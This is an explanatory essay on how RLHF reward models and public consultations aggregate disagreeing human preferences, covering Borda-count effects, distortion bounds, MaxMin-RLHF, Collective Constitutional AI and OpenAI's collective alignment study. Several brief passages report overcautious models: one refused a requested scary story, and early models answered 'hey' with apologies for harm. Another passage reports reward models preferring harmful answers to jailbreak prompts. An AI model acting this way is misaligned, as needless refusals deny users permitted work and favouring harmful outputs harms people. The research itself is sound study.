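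Suppose ten residents compare two answers to a question about insulin. Six are healthy and slightly prefer X, which is short and general. They value X at 1 and Y at 0. The other four have diabetes and need the detail in Y. They value Y at 10 and X at 0. Everyone always chooses the answer they value more, so X wins 60% of the comparisons. The model therefore fits the gap at which σ equals 0.6, which is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 in favour of X, although total utility is 6 for X and 40 for Y. The gap would be the same if the four residents valued Y at 10,000, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how much.

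The third step can magnify a small gap in reward. In the ideal case, the trained assistant gives each answer with a probability proportional to its starting probability times eᵏʳ, where r is the answer's reward and k measures how hard the developer pushes towards high rewards. If the assistant started by giving X and Y equally often, it gives X 60% of the time when k is 1 and 98% of the time when k is 10. When k is 10, the residents with diabetes get the answer they need less than once in fifty tries.

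Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent projects replace the annotators' labels for each pair of answers with the majority's choice before fitting the model. This discards the size of the majority, so a 60% majority counts the same as a 99% one. The model then ranks answers by how many others they beat by majority vote, a method voting theorists call the Copeland rule.

### The Borda count inside the reward model

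Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when there is "hidden context", ordinary pooling produces rewards that rank answers by their Borda count. Hidden context is anything that affects people's comparisons but is not an input to the reward model, such as an annotator's identity, income, or instructions. In this setting, an answer's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to the alternatives.

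At the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for each answer equals the answer's actual average win rate. Raising an answer's reward always raises its predicted win rate, so an answer that wins more often on average must have the higher reward.

In the nine residents' pairwise votes on the three policies, the mixed policy B has an average win rate of 61%, and the frank policy A and the cautious policy C each average 44%. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes scores B about 0.45 above A and C, which tie. The Borda count gives the same order.

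The theorem assumes that the developer has unlimited data and samples pairs evenly, and that the reward model can give each answer any score. Halpern and colleagues also state it for uneven sampling, provided the developer draws the two answers in each pair independently. The Borda count then gives more weight to opponents that appear more often, so the developer's choice of which answers to show affects which answer wins.

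Pooling preferences is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the reward model ranks answers by average utility if people's departures from the average opinion are independent and random, with the same spread for every answer. Pooling goes wrong when one answer matters enormously to a few people. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which spares the majority a little reading but may keep some poorer students from going to college.

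Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that pooling can misrank answers even when, for every pair, most of the feedback favours the answer with the higher average utility. No method that is given only error-free comparisons, without the hidden context, can recover the ranking by average utility in every case, however many comparisons are collected.

The Borda count replaces a person's utility for each answer with that answer's percentile in her ranking of all the answers. Her top answer therefore counts the same whether she likes it a little or depends on it. This hurts the residents with diabetes, but it helps keep extreme preferences from dominating, as they can when utilities are added up. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Halpern and colleagues mention a different complaint, that the Borda count favours bland answers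 nobody minds over distinctive ones that people either love or hate.

Pooling also fails independence, as the Borda count does. This causes more trouble with language models than with elections because a model can word the same answer in dozens of ways. Suppose the supplier adds a second wording of policy C that residents can't tell from the first, so they choose between the two at random. A's average win rate stays at 44%, but C's rises to 46%, and C moves ahead of A without anyone changing their mind. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy from 2025 that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, though someone still has to decide when two answers are similar enough to count as duplicates.

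Annotators can also exploit the rule. An annotator who wants the frank policy and sees the mixed one as its main rival may falsely claim to prefer the cautious policy to the mixed one.

### Ignoring a unanimous preference

A real reward model can't score each answer separately, because it has to score answers that nobody has compared. It calculates every score from features of the text, and a change in the weight of one feature changes many scores at once. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest version, a linear model that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. They asked whether it meets two conditions:

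- Pareto optimality: Arrow's Pareto condition, with rewards in place of the collective ranking.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the model is able to produce that ranking, it does.

"Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback" proves that Bradley-Terry fitting can violate two basic requirements, even when every annotator supplies a complete ranking. Pareto optimality requires ranking one option above another if every annotator prefers it. Pairwise majority consistency requires the final ranking to agree with the majority on every pair of options, whenever the reward model can produce such a ranking. A broad family of related methods, which penalise the model more heavily the further its rewards depart from someone's choice, can also violate both requirements.

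An example similar to their proof shows how this can happen. Suppose the model scores answers on frankness and plain wording. Sixty per cent of annotators like frankness and like plain wording even more. The rest dislike frankness and don't care about wording. The training data contains a very frank answer in plain words, a moderately frank answer in plain words, and a cautious answer full of jargon. In every pair, 60% choose the franker answer. Frankness alone fits that pattern well, so the model gives wording little or no weight.

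Suppose there is another cautious answer, slightly plainer and slightly less frank than the one with jargon. Everybody prefers the new answer, the majority for its wording and the minority for its caution. But the two cautious answers differ so little that comparing them barely affects the weights, and the model can still give the new one a lower reward because it is less frank.

Halpern and colleagues concede that perfect unanimity will be rare in practice, but they think the failure matters because every standard voting rule avoids it in an ordinary election. They also report that Hollender and Kraiczy have extended the result from linear models to richer ones. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) returns to both conditions for linear models. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) studies the question in a metric setting, which uses distances,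 whereas most earlier work treated the alternatives as an unstructured list. The proofs establish that the failures are possible, but not how often they occur in a particular developer's reward model.

Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that meets both conditions. It allows only rankings that a linear model can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Of the answers that could come first in such a ranking, the rule ranks first the one that beats the most other answers in pairwise majority votes, and it fills the remaining places in the same way. The developer needs to know only which answer the majority prefers in each pair and which preferences are unanimous, and she could estimate both from a sample.

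The rule has drawbacks. It can produce the same ranking for two groups of annotators separately, but a different ranking when the developer pools the groups. It also ignores how strongly people feel, so it would choose X for the ten residents. Ge and colleagues present their work as a way to compare methods and do not claim that their rule trains better assistants.

### How far average utility can fall

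The example so far assumes that the ten residents make no mistakes. Real people sometimes pick the answer they like less, and they probably do so less often when they care more, so the frequency of their mistakes gives some information about the intensity of their preferences. Suppose each resident chooses according to her own Bradley-Terry model. The six healthy residents, who prefer X by a gap of 1, choose it 73% of the time, and the other four almost never do. X then wins only 44% of the comparisons, so the pooled model favours Y.

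Once a preference is fairly strong, choice rates carry little information about how much stronger it gets, because they cannot exceed 100%. If the healthy residents valued X at 3, they would choose it 95% of the time. X would then win 57% of the comparisons, so the pooled model would favour it again, although total utility would be 18 for X and 40 for Y.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much average utility can be lost this way. It puts every user's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and uses a number β for how reliably choices follow utilities. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any system could achieve to the average utility of the system the method produces. When the ten residents choose without mistakes, an assistant that always answers X has a ratio of 40 to 6, or about 6.7.

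| Method | Worst-case distortion for large β |
|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per user | at least about β/2 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | about β/2 |
| RLHF, with no limit on drift from the starting model | at least about β, at most of order β² |
| RLHF, with a limit on drift | can grow exponentially with β |

The first row gives a limit on what any method can learn from such data. Gölz and colleagues prove it with a population in which a small minority values one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the majority places a tiny value on every answer except the special one. They choose the group sizes so that comparisons between any two answers split 50:50. The data then look the same whichever answer is special, so no method can identify it.

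Gölz and colleagues suppose that a user picks her least favourite answer over her favourite 1% of the time, which makes β about 4.6. Nash learning, an alternative to RLHF, then has a distortion of at most about 2.34, so it achieves at least 43% of the best possible average utility. For RLHF without a limit on drift, their upper bound on distortion is the square of Nash learning's, about 5.5, which guarantees only 18% of the best possible average utility.

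The exponential result depends on a mismatch between the comparisons and the assistant's starting behaviour. Suppose most comparisons involve a popular answer that the starting model almost never gives, and the limit on drift stops the assistant from learning to give it. In practice the assistant has to choose between two other answers that annotators rarely compared with each other. Their rewards depend mainly on how each compared with the popular answer, so a tiny minority that strongly favours the worse one can give it the higher reward. If the developer selects the two answers in each pair together rather than independently, the distortion can be unlimited.

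These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how RLHF behaves when the responses being compared come from the starting model, as in the textbook procedure. Their results give a reason to check where those responses come from, but do not show that existing assistants lose nearly this much. Average utility is also a modest standard, since an assistant could maximize it and still serve some residents badly.

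### The case for social choice theory

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer et al., 2024) argues that developers should draw on social choice theory when annotators disagree. The results on RLHF support much of this case. Researchers used voting theory to recognise the Borda count in a statistical procedure, and knowing its properties led them to look for problems with near-duplicates and insincere feedback. The theory also supplies alternatives with known properties, which developers can compare before training a model.

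One objection is that disagreement between annotators is often just error. If ten residents judge whether a dose exceeds the safe limit, there is a right answer, and it makes sense to treat their judgements as noisy estimates of it. Ge and colleagues accept that the usual statistical approach suits such cases. They recommend studying which axioms a method satisfies when people disagree because their values or priorities differ. But a pool of comparisons about health advice will contain both kinds of disagreement, often within a single pair of answers, and the Bradley-Terry model treats them alike.

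Elections also differ from AI training in ways that weaken the theory's guarantees. Voters choose from a short list of candidates, while an assistant can write an unlimited number of answers to questions that no annotator has seen. Halpern and colleagues add that a reward model is only an intermediate product, so it may satisfy a condition that the assistant trained on it violates.

Some democratic theorists object to aggregation more generally. Bachmann and colleagues summarise the argument that alignment should make room for deliberation, moral disagreement and values that change as people talk. An aggregation rule takes people's preferences as they stand, so the council can't learn from its result that residents might have agreed after an evening's discussion. Bachmann and colleagues agree that democratic governance involves more than aggregation, and use social choice theory to analyse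 collective decisions, including those that follow deliberation.

Each objection identifies a problem that a better aggregation rule would not fix. But a developer who accepts all of them and then trains on pooled comparisons is still using an aggregation rule, a variant of the Borda count, so the objections don't justify leaving that rule unexamined.

### Repairs that keep one pool

In Nash learning from human feedback, the developer trains a model to predict what share of people would prefer one answer to another, rather than giving each answer its own reward. Two versions of the assistant then play a game in which both answer the same question and each scores the predicted share of people who prefer its answer. The goal is a version that does at least as well as any rival on average. In practice, the developer approximates this version by having the assistant play against versions of itself.

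If one answer beats every other by a majority, this method always gives that answer, so it would choose policy B for the nine residents. If majorities form a cycle, as they did for the three residents in Condorcet's example, it gives each policy a third of the time. Halpern and colleagues see this mixture as a record of unresolved disagreement. The council may like the mixture less, because two patients with the same symptom could get different advice by chance. Very close variants of an answer can still change the result, although exact copies can't.

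The method has the best worst-case guarantee available, but it doesn't help the residents with diabetes if nobody makes mistakes. X beats Y by six to four, so without a limit on drift the assistant would always give X. RLHF with k set to 1 would give those residents Y 40% of the time.

A second repair is to collect more information from each person. If everyone makes a single anonymous comparison, a town split evenly between two strong opinions produces the same data as a town where nobody cares. Halpern and colleagues report research showing that, under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons from each annotator can be enough to work out what types of people the population contains and in what proportions. A developer could then choose which objective to pursue, including a more egalitarian one. Letting annotators choose the best of three answers can help in a similar way, and the time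 they take to decide may indicate how strongly they feel. The developer has to record which comparisons came from the same person, which raises privacy questions, and the extra data helps only if her method uses those links. Gölz and colleagues proved that the limit of about β/2 still applies to both RLHF and Nash learning when each user makes several comparisons.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a third repair. Their reward model outputs a range of possible scores for each answer, and a wide range may indicate hidden context. They tested it on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which some annotators had judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The text itself explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The model therefore detected that the combined data contained two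 standards, even though its training data did not identify them.

They then scored each answer by the bottom end of its range, which penalises answers that some annotators would strongly reject. They tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a chatbot to produce harmful content. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 25% of these prompts. The better of the two new versions did so for 13%, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The researchers did not train a chatbot with these models, so the figures describe only the reward models.

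Scoring by the bottom end of the range suits questions of safety, where a serious objection from a few people should often be decisive. It could backfire with the insulin question, because some residents object to each answer and the result depends on the model's estimate of how strong their objections are. That estimate is based on comparisons and on assumptions about the shape of the range.

### Separate reward models for separate groups

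If one reward model can't represent everyone, a developer can train several. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) begin by proving that a single reward model must fall short for a group, by an amount that grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the feedback shrinks. In a test with two groups of simulated users who supplied equal amounts of feedback, a single reward model correctly predicted the first group's choices 67% of the time and the second group's 70% of the time. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, accuracy rose to 72% for the majority and fell to 42%, worse than chance, for the minority.

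The method has two stages. The first sorts annotators into groups without using group labels. It starts with several reward models, assigns each annotator to the model that best predicts that annotator's choices, refits each model to its assigned annotators, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The second stage applies maximin to these groups to train one assistant for all of them. Each step finds the group whose reward model currently gives the assistant the lowest average reward and adjusts the assistant to raise that reward.

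Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on three pairs of groups, using the open language model Tulu2-7B. The table shows how often the trained model's answers beat the original model's for the second group.

| Pair of groups | One reward model, second group outnumbered 10 to 1 | One reward model, equal groups | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 45.1% | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| Second pair | 46.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% |
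| Third pair | 45.0% | 52.6% | 55.6% |

Against the skewed pools, the second group gains 10 to 15 percentage points. The largest gain, from 45.1% to 60%, is an improvement of about a third. The pool with equal groups looks like the fairer comparison, because Chakraborty and colleagues describe sorting users who were evenly divided between the two groups. Against that pool, the second group gains 8, 2 and 3 points. The first group also does slightly better, by 1 to 2 points.

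The tests used only 50 prompts, so differences of 2 or 3 points could be chance. GPT-4 both simulated the annotators and judged the results. Each simulated user followed one of two written descriptions of what to prefer, and the researchers set the method to look for two groups. It sorted every user correctly after four rounds, which is encouraging, but real residents are unlikely to fall into such distinct groups. The experiments are good evidence that a skewed pool harms a minority, but weaker evidence that the new method helps more than collecting balanced feedback would.

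The maximin step has a problem that a larger experiment would not solve. Even if the method correctly separated the six healthy residents from the four with diabetes and knew their true utilities, maximin would favor the healthy residents because they can never get more than 1 from any answer. It would give X 91% of the time, so that every resident got an average utility of 0.91. Total utility would then be about 9, while always giving Y would produce 40.

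Comparisons of options don't reveal those utilities, so to use maximin the developer would have to decide how one person's utilities compare with another's. Adding 5 to both of each healthy resident's scores changes none of their choices, but maximin then gives X only 45% of the time.

### People inside the wrong group

A method that protects groups can protect only the groups it has found. Suppose the supplier asks for two groups, and a preference for long or short answers best explains the ten residents' choices across all their comparisons. Each group has five residents, including two of the four who have diabetes. On the insulin question, three people in each group prefer X and two prefer Y. Each group's reward model is fitted to pooled comparisons, so each scores X above Y by ln(0.6/0.4), the same 0.41 as before. X therefore scores higher whichever group counts as worst off, and the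 assistant learns to give X. The residents with diabetes are no better off than with a single reward model, and the developer's figures now show the two groups in full agreement.

Using more groups might separate them, but each reward model would then have fewer comparisons to learn from. If every annotator were a group, the assistant would serve whichever individual appears worst off, and that person may only have clicked carelessly. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues built on MaxMin-RLHF to describe a society by several value systems, and their method could miss the same people. A few residents who differ from their neighbours on only one question would add little to the method's scores for fit and distinctness, no matter how much that question matters to them.

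The supplier could define groups in advance, for example by neighbourhood or age, but pooling within each group would still hide a minority whose needs don't match those divisions. The patient who never goes online has compared no answers and belongs to none of the groups.

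## Public consultations that set rules for AI systems

Residents who compare pairs of answers never see the objective that their choices produce. The council could instead ask them directly what rules the assistant should follow and write those rules from their replies. Several organisations have run such consultations since 2019. In each one, somebody chose the participants, worded the question, combined the replies and edited the result, and each step affected what reached the AI system.

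### Models that vote on food donations

412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, delivers surplus food to organisations such as food pantries. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) gives an early account of a project to let stakeholders help decide where each donation goes. A few dozen volunteer drivers, employees of the nonprofit, and representatives of donors and recipients served as voters, and the options were the hundreds of organisations that could receive food. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues published the resulting framework, WeBuildAI, in 2019.

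A few dozen people can't rank hundreds of pantries for every food donation, such as a bakery's leftover bread, so WeBuildAI gives each participant a model of her own preferences that ranks the pantries for her. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) explains that the system then combines the models' rankings with a Borda count. The designers chose this rule deliberately, and each person's ranking stays separate until the vote. A reward model fitted to pooled comparisons also ranks answers by Borda count, but its developer may not know it.

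WeBuildAI also weights the stakeholder groups, which can decide the result. For example, a donation could go to a nearby pantry, one further away, or the most distant one, in the poorest district. The volunteers rank the pantries from nearest to farthest, and the recipient organisations rank them in reverse. If the two groups have equal weight, all three pantries tie. If the volunteers have 60% of the weight, the nearby pantry wins with 1.2 points, against 1 for the middle one and 0.8 for the distant one. If the recipients have 60%, the distant pantry wins by the same margin. Bachmann and colleagues argue that stakeholders should set such weights democratically, perhaps through a council that deliberates with expert advice, so that technical staff can't use them to override everyone else. That seems right, although someone would still have to choose the council's members.

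*The Right to AI* (2025) cites WeBuildAI as evidence that participation can bring a system's results closer to local values, and that people trust a system more when they understand how and why it uses particular data. Participants in such projects also know the decision well, because they drive the vans or run the pantries. Far more people have a stake in how a general-purpose chatbot should behave, but few know as much about that question.

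### A constitution written from public votes

Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, trains a language model on a written list of principles called a constitution. A grader model judges which of two possible answers to a prompt better fits a principle. Training then uses these judgements much as it would use human comparisons. Because the principles are in plain language, members of the public can propose and vote on them.

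In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked members of the American public to help set rules for an AI system. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process in enough detail to follow each decision. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography, but couldn't match them by race. The organisers admitted only people who said they had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months.

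The organisers used this filter because pilot studies without it produced a lot of spam and confused statements. They assumed that it would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had already heard of ChatGPT. But the filter required people to have discussed AI and read about it, which is much more demanding than having heard of ChatGPT. The sample probably represents Americans who were already following the subject.

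Participants used Polis, an open-source platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They could agree, disagree or pass, and they had to cast at least 30 votes before adding a statement. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 per person. The paper gives an average of 34 per person, but that figure matches the average per statement. Participants did not discuss the statements, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that discussion might have produced more considered views.

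To show participants what a useful statement looked like, the organisers started with 21 of their own, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. They think these examples are unlikely to have made much difference, because 275 statements remained after moderation and mainly the earliest voters would have seen the examples. There is some reason to doubt this, because nine of the organisers' 21 statements reappear almost word for word in the final text, including those about torture, threats and giving information only when confident of it. Participants did approve these nine, and might well have proposed something similar unprompted.

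The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the submissions alone, using criteria set in advance. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and anything a constitution could not put into effect, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity. It rewrote statements instead of deleting them where possible. Few of the more than a thousand participants voted on each of the 275 remaining statements. The average would be about 139 votes per statement even if none of the votes had gone to removed statements.

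### Agreement across opinion groups

Polis sorts participants by how they vote. It places people who vote alike near each other on a two-dimensional map and then divides the map into clusters. Here it found two opinion groups, with 708 people in one and 386 in the other. (These figures come from before the organisers removed invalid participants, which is why they add up to more than 1,002.)

The organisers then scored each statement by its group-aware consensus. For two groups, A and B, the formula is

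GAC = P(agree | A) × P(agree | B)

where P(agree | A) is the estimated chance that a random member of group A agrees with the statement. This is the Nash product again, with groups in place of people and rates of agreement in place of utilities. The smaller group counts as much as the larger one, and if nobody in one group agrees, the score is zero. A pass lowers the score just as a disagreement does.

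*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule, because principles that most participants chose would govern everyone. Huang and colleagues chose the measure partly to protect people from "tyranny of the majority", and it protects some of them. Suppose one participant in ten rejects a statement and everyone else agrees. If all the objectors belong to the smaller group, they make up 28% of that group, and the score is about 0.717. If they are spread evenly over both groups, the score is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The cut-off in this consultation was 0.723, so the objectors could block the statement in the first case but not in the second.

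So the rule protects a minority that votes as a bloc across many statements, but does little for people who share one urgent need and otherwise vote like their neighbours, as the residents with diabetes might. The researchers did not break the votes down by demographic group, because they worried about privacy and about claiming to speak for particular groups. They concede that a breakdown could help ensure that marginalised people are adequately represented. Without one, the published analysis doesn't show whether, for example, older people rejected a principle that passed.

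The organisers took the 95 highest-scoring public statements because Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas. They matched the number to make the two texts comparable and training more likely to work, so the cut-off had no democratic meaning. They then merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction, which left 75 principles. Anthropic's blog post *Collective Constitutional AI*, which has the same title as the paper, says that keeping the duplicates might have better preserved majority opinion, and that the team was not sure it had made the right trade-off. All 75 principles had equal standing, although participants presumably cared more about some than others.

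Rewording participants' statements as training principles could change their meaning. "The AI should not do X" sets a limit, but the training format, "Choose the response that is least X", favors as little X as possible. Under one principle, the grader chooses the response that is "least scary". When asked for a very scary story about death, the trained model declined, while the standard model wrote one. Participants who didn't want a frightening AI may not have meant to stop it from writing scary stories on request.

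### The statements that divided people

Participants agreed on most statements. Huang and colleagues measured polarisation on a scale from 0, where everyone votes the same way, to 1, where the vote splits evenly. The median was 0.25, which corresponds to a split of about 87 to 13 if nobody passes. The researchers suggest that public participation in AI could overcome partisan divides.

Much of this agreement concerns statements that hardly anyone would reject, such as that an AI should be respectful, reliable or friendly. The researchers point out that people can agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it. Of the eight examples that the organisers had marked as potentially controversial before the vote, only the one on conspiracy theories has a close counterpart in the final constitution. The others include protecting free speech even when content is offensive, prioritising marginalised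 communities, and supporting democracy. Another example put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. The researchers list these last two among the conflicting public statements that failed for lack of consensus, though they had written both themselves.

Leaving out divisive statements makes sense if the aim is a text that nobody will strongly reject, but the system still has to act on the questions those statements raised. Suppose the town ran this process and Polis found one group that wanted a frank assistant and another that wanted a cautious one. "The assistant should name the likely cause of a symptom" might win 90% of the first group and 30% of the second, for a score of 0.27. "The assistant should refer anyone with a possibly serious symptom" would also score low, because too few of the first group would support it. With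 both statements left out, the town's constitution would require the assistant to be clear, honest and kind, but how frank it was would depend on the supplier's training.

Under Anthropic's standard constitution, the model should not offer medical advice. The public constitution has no such principle, although one of the organisers' examples was that the AI should not act as if it were giving official professional advice, medical or legal. Its principles include being as helpful as possible and avoiding harm, but it does not rank them. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model, but think these decisions need much more human input.

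### What the public constitution changed

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The table gives the models' scores on a test of general knowledge and a test of school mathematics, along with their Elo ratings from comparisons by human raters. A higher Elo rating means winning more comparisons.

| Measure | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
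| General knowledge (accuracy) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (accuracy) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The public model was about as capable and helpful as the standard model. On harmlessness, the paper reports a barely statistically significant lead for the standard model, while Anthropic's post reports no significant difference. The difference is small in either case, since a 22-point gap means that raters would prefer the standard model about 53% of the time.

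The models differed most clearly in social bias. The public model gave fewer stereotyped answers on all nine dimensions of a standard test, with an especially large improvement on disability. This may be because the public constitution, unlike the standard one, includes a principle that responses should be accessible to people with disabilities. The public model was also more likely to answer controversial questions that evidence can settle. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the landings were real, while the standard model declined to take a position.

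On political survey questions, however, its answers matched Americans' opinions less well than the standard model's did, by two to three percentage points for every group from very liberal to very conservative. Huang and colleagues think this is because it refused such questions more often, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. Their explanation is reasonable, and it means that matching people's opinions and following the rules they choose can be different objectives.

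None of these tests directly measured whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that no one had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any specific principle. Decisions outside the constitution also mattered a great deal. Early versions of both models would answer "hey" with an apology for having been inappropriate and harmful, because harmlessness data made up too much of the training mix. The developers fixed this by giving that data less weight, guided by human evaluations. The public's votes did not determine this balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, which is very similar to the choice between the town's frank and cautious settings.

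Anthropic used the public constitution to train an experimental model. When it published the results in October 2023, the Claude models that customers used relied on a constitution curated by company employees.

### Writing statements that dissenters can accept

Group-aware consensus can select only from existing statements, whereas the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in 2024, writes new ones. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a social or political question. A language model drafts several statements meant to express what the group has in common. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick the most promising drafts. The members rank these themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to draft new versions, and the members vote again.

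Participants in the experiments preferred these statements to ones written by human mediators, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided after the process. The researchers compared the wording of the statements with the participants' opinions and found that successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position. A virtual citizens' assembly that matched the British population demographically produced similar results.

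This would help the town if its two groups disagreed less than their votes implied. A resident who wants frank answers and one who wants caution might both accept an assistant that names likely causes but begins with the signs that someone should go to the clinic immediately. Voting on the two original statements would not have revealed that policy. Skilful wording can also hide a disagreement. Everyone might endorse "be as frank as safety allows" but mean different things by "safety", in which case the assistant would be no easier to configure.

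Minorities face a related risk because a statement can mention their concerns and still recommend what the majority wanted. A dissenter may approve of the statement because it treats her view fairly, and her approval then looks like agreement with the policy. The experiments tested whether people endorsed statements about public issues, but did not train an AI system on those statements. They therefore do not show whether rules written this way would satisfy the same people once a system applied them.

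### OpenAI's comparison of public opinion with its own rules

OpenAI starts from an existing document, its Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. Some parts are hard rules that users and outside developers can't override, and others are defaults that apply until someone asks for something different.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, and gave reasons. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. They did not comment on the Model Spec itself. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying it, and participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time.

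OpenAI concluded that people largely agree with the document, but the 80% average is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The company acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules, so some of the agreement may come from that earlier training. The average also doesn't show whether every participant disagreed with the document a fifth of the time or a fifth of them disagreed with it every time. The study concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements to future research.

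The researchers then looked for changes that would close the gaps, which mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. In one method, a reasoning model proposed amendments and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses, drafted amendments, and used a model to check whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would value attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this point, but a researcher could not read a million people's responses this way. Neither method included asking participants whether they supported the final proposals.

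OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), it clarified its rules on political persuasion: its models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the party or topic, as long as the content does not exploit the characteristics of particular people or groups to manipulate them. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular audiences, and a large share wanted the models to write erotica for consenting adults. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI rejected the request for tailored content because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale, and postponed erotica until it had done more research and product work.

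OpenAI had a good reason to refuse tailored political content. Participants judged one answer at a time, so they could not see from the task what millions of personalised political messages might do. However, the same argument could justify setting aside almost any public preference, because every study leaves out some consequences. A council in OpenAI's position could explain the missing risk to the participants and ask them again.

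OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules that have higher authority in the document. The public therefore has the least influence over the rules that users cannot change for themselves. There is a safety argument for this, since those rules cover things like help with weapons, but users who disagree with them can change them only through a collective decision.

Unlike the public constitution, these amendments were meant for models in general use, and OpenAI said it would include them in the next release of the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that staff from across the company approve the final text, and that public feedback is one source of changes, alongside internal testing, safety policy and new products. It adds that training can lag behind the document, so an adopted change affects a deployed model's behavior only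 as far as training has succeeded.

### Whether a consultation gives a mandate

A developer that has consulted a thousand people may want to say that the public chose its rules. A policy memo from Anthropic (2023) calls Collective Constitutional AI a flexible way to bring "democratic processes into AI development", and the website's instructions told participants that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". A mandate is a stronger claim, because it would mean that the people affected had authorised the rules and that the developer was bound to follow them.

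Huang and colleagues say they want to avoid strong claims that their participants represent the will of the American public. They defend the process as a step towards procedural fairness, the idea Gabriel recommends, because every participant had an equal ability to speak and vote. That defence works only for the people who were admitted, not for those the screening questions turned away or the many people outside the United States who use the same kinds of systems. OpenAI's sample was more international, but it had only about 1,000 people, all of whom could read English.

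Even with a larger and better sample, participants would not control which questions they are asked. Both companies asked how a chatbot should behave, but not who should profit from it or whether to build it, one of the earlier decisions that Bachmann and colleagues also want the public to share in. Some narrowing is unavoidable. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that a constitution could not implement, and by putting those to a vote, the researchers would have promised something they couldn't deliver. But in a consultation only about behavior, a resident who thinks the town should hire a nurse instead of buying an assistant could not record that opinion, and the council could not fairly count her participation as support for the assistant.

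The organisers also kept the final decision. OpenAI could decline proposals that many participants supported, and Anthropic had not committed itself to using the public constitution in its products. Both were open about this, and Anthropic published a long list of its own judgement calls so that others could criticise them. Their strongest reply is that employees usually write the rules with no public input. The consultations revealed gaps left by that approach, such as the missing principle on disability. Like a good opinion poll, they provide useful evidence about what people want, but they do not authorise anyone to govern.

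The town council is better placed than either company, because residents elected it and can vote it out. It could treat a consultation only as advice. It could also commit itself in advance, for example by promising to adopt any policy within set budget and safety limits, publish its reasons for each refusal, and let residents vote on the final text. Residents would need to vote separately on whether the assistant should give frank or cautious advice, since a search for consensus would leave that choice out. *The Right to AI* warns that people tire of repeated consultations that lead to no tangible result, and residents would have good reason to ignore the next one if their votes left the assistant unchanged.

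## Collective goods and whether they can be valued as one unit

Votes, rankings and comparisons all come from individuals, but some of what a community values does not seem to belong to individuals in the same way. One example is the minority language that some of the farm families speak. Suppose the supplier offers to build a version of the assistant that speaks it, using recordings of the families' conversations and stories. When the council tries to decide what this would be worth, a resident objects that the language belongs to the whole community and should count as a single unit. She could mean any of three things, and an argument for one may not support the others.

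### Three meanings of "a single unit"

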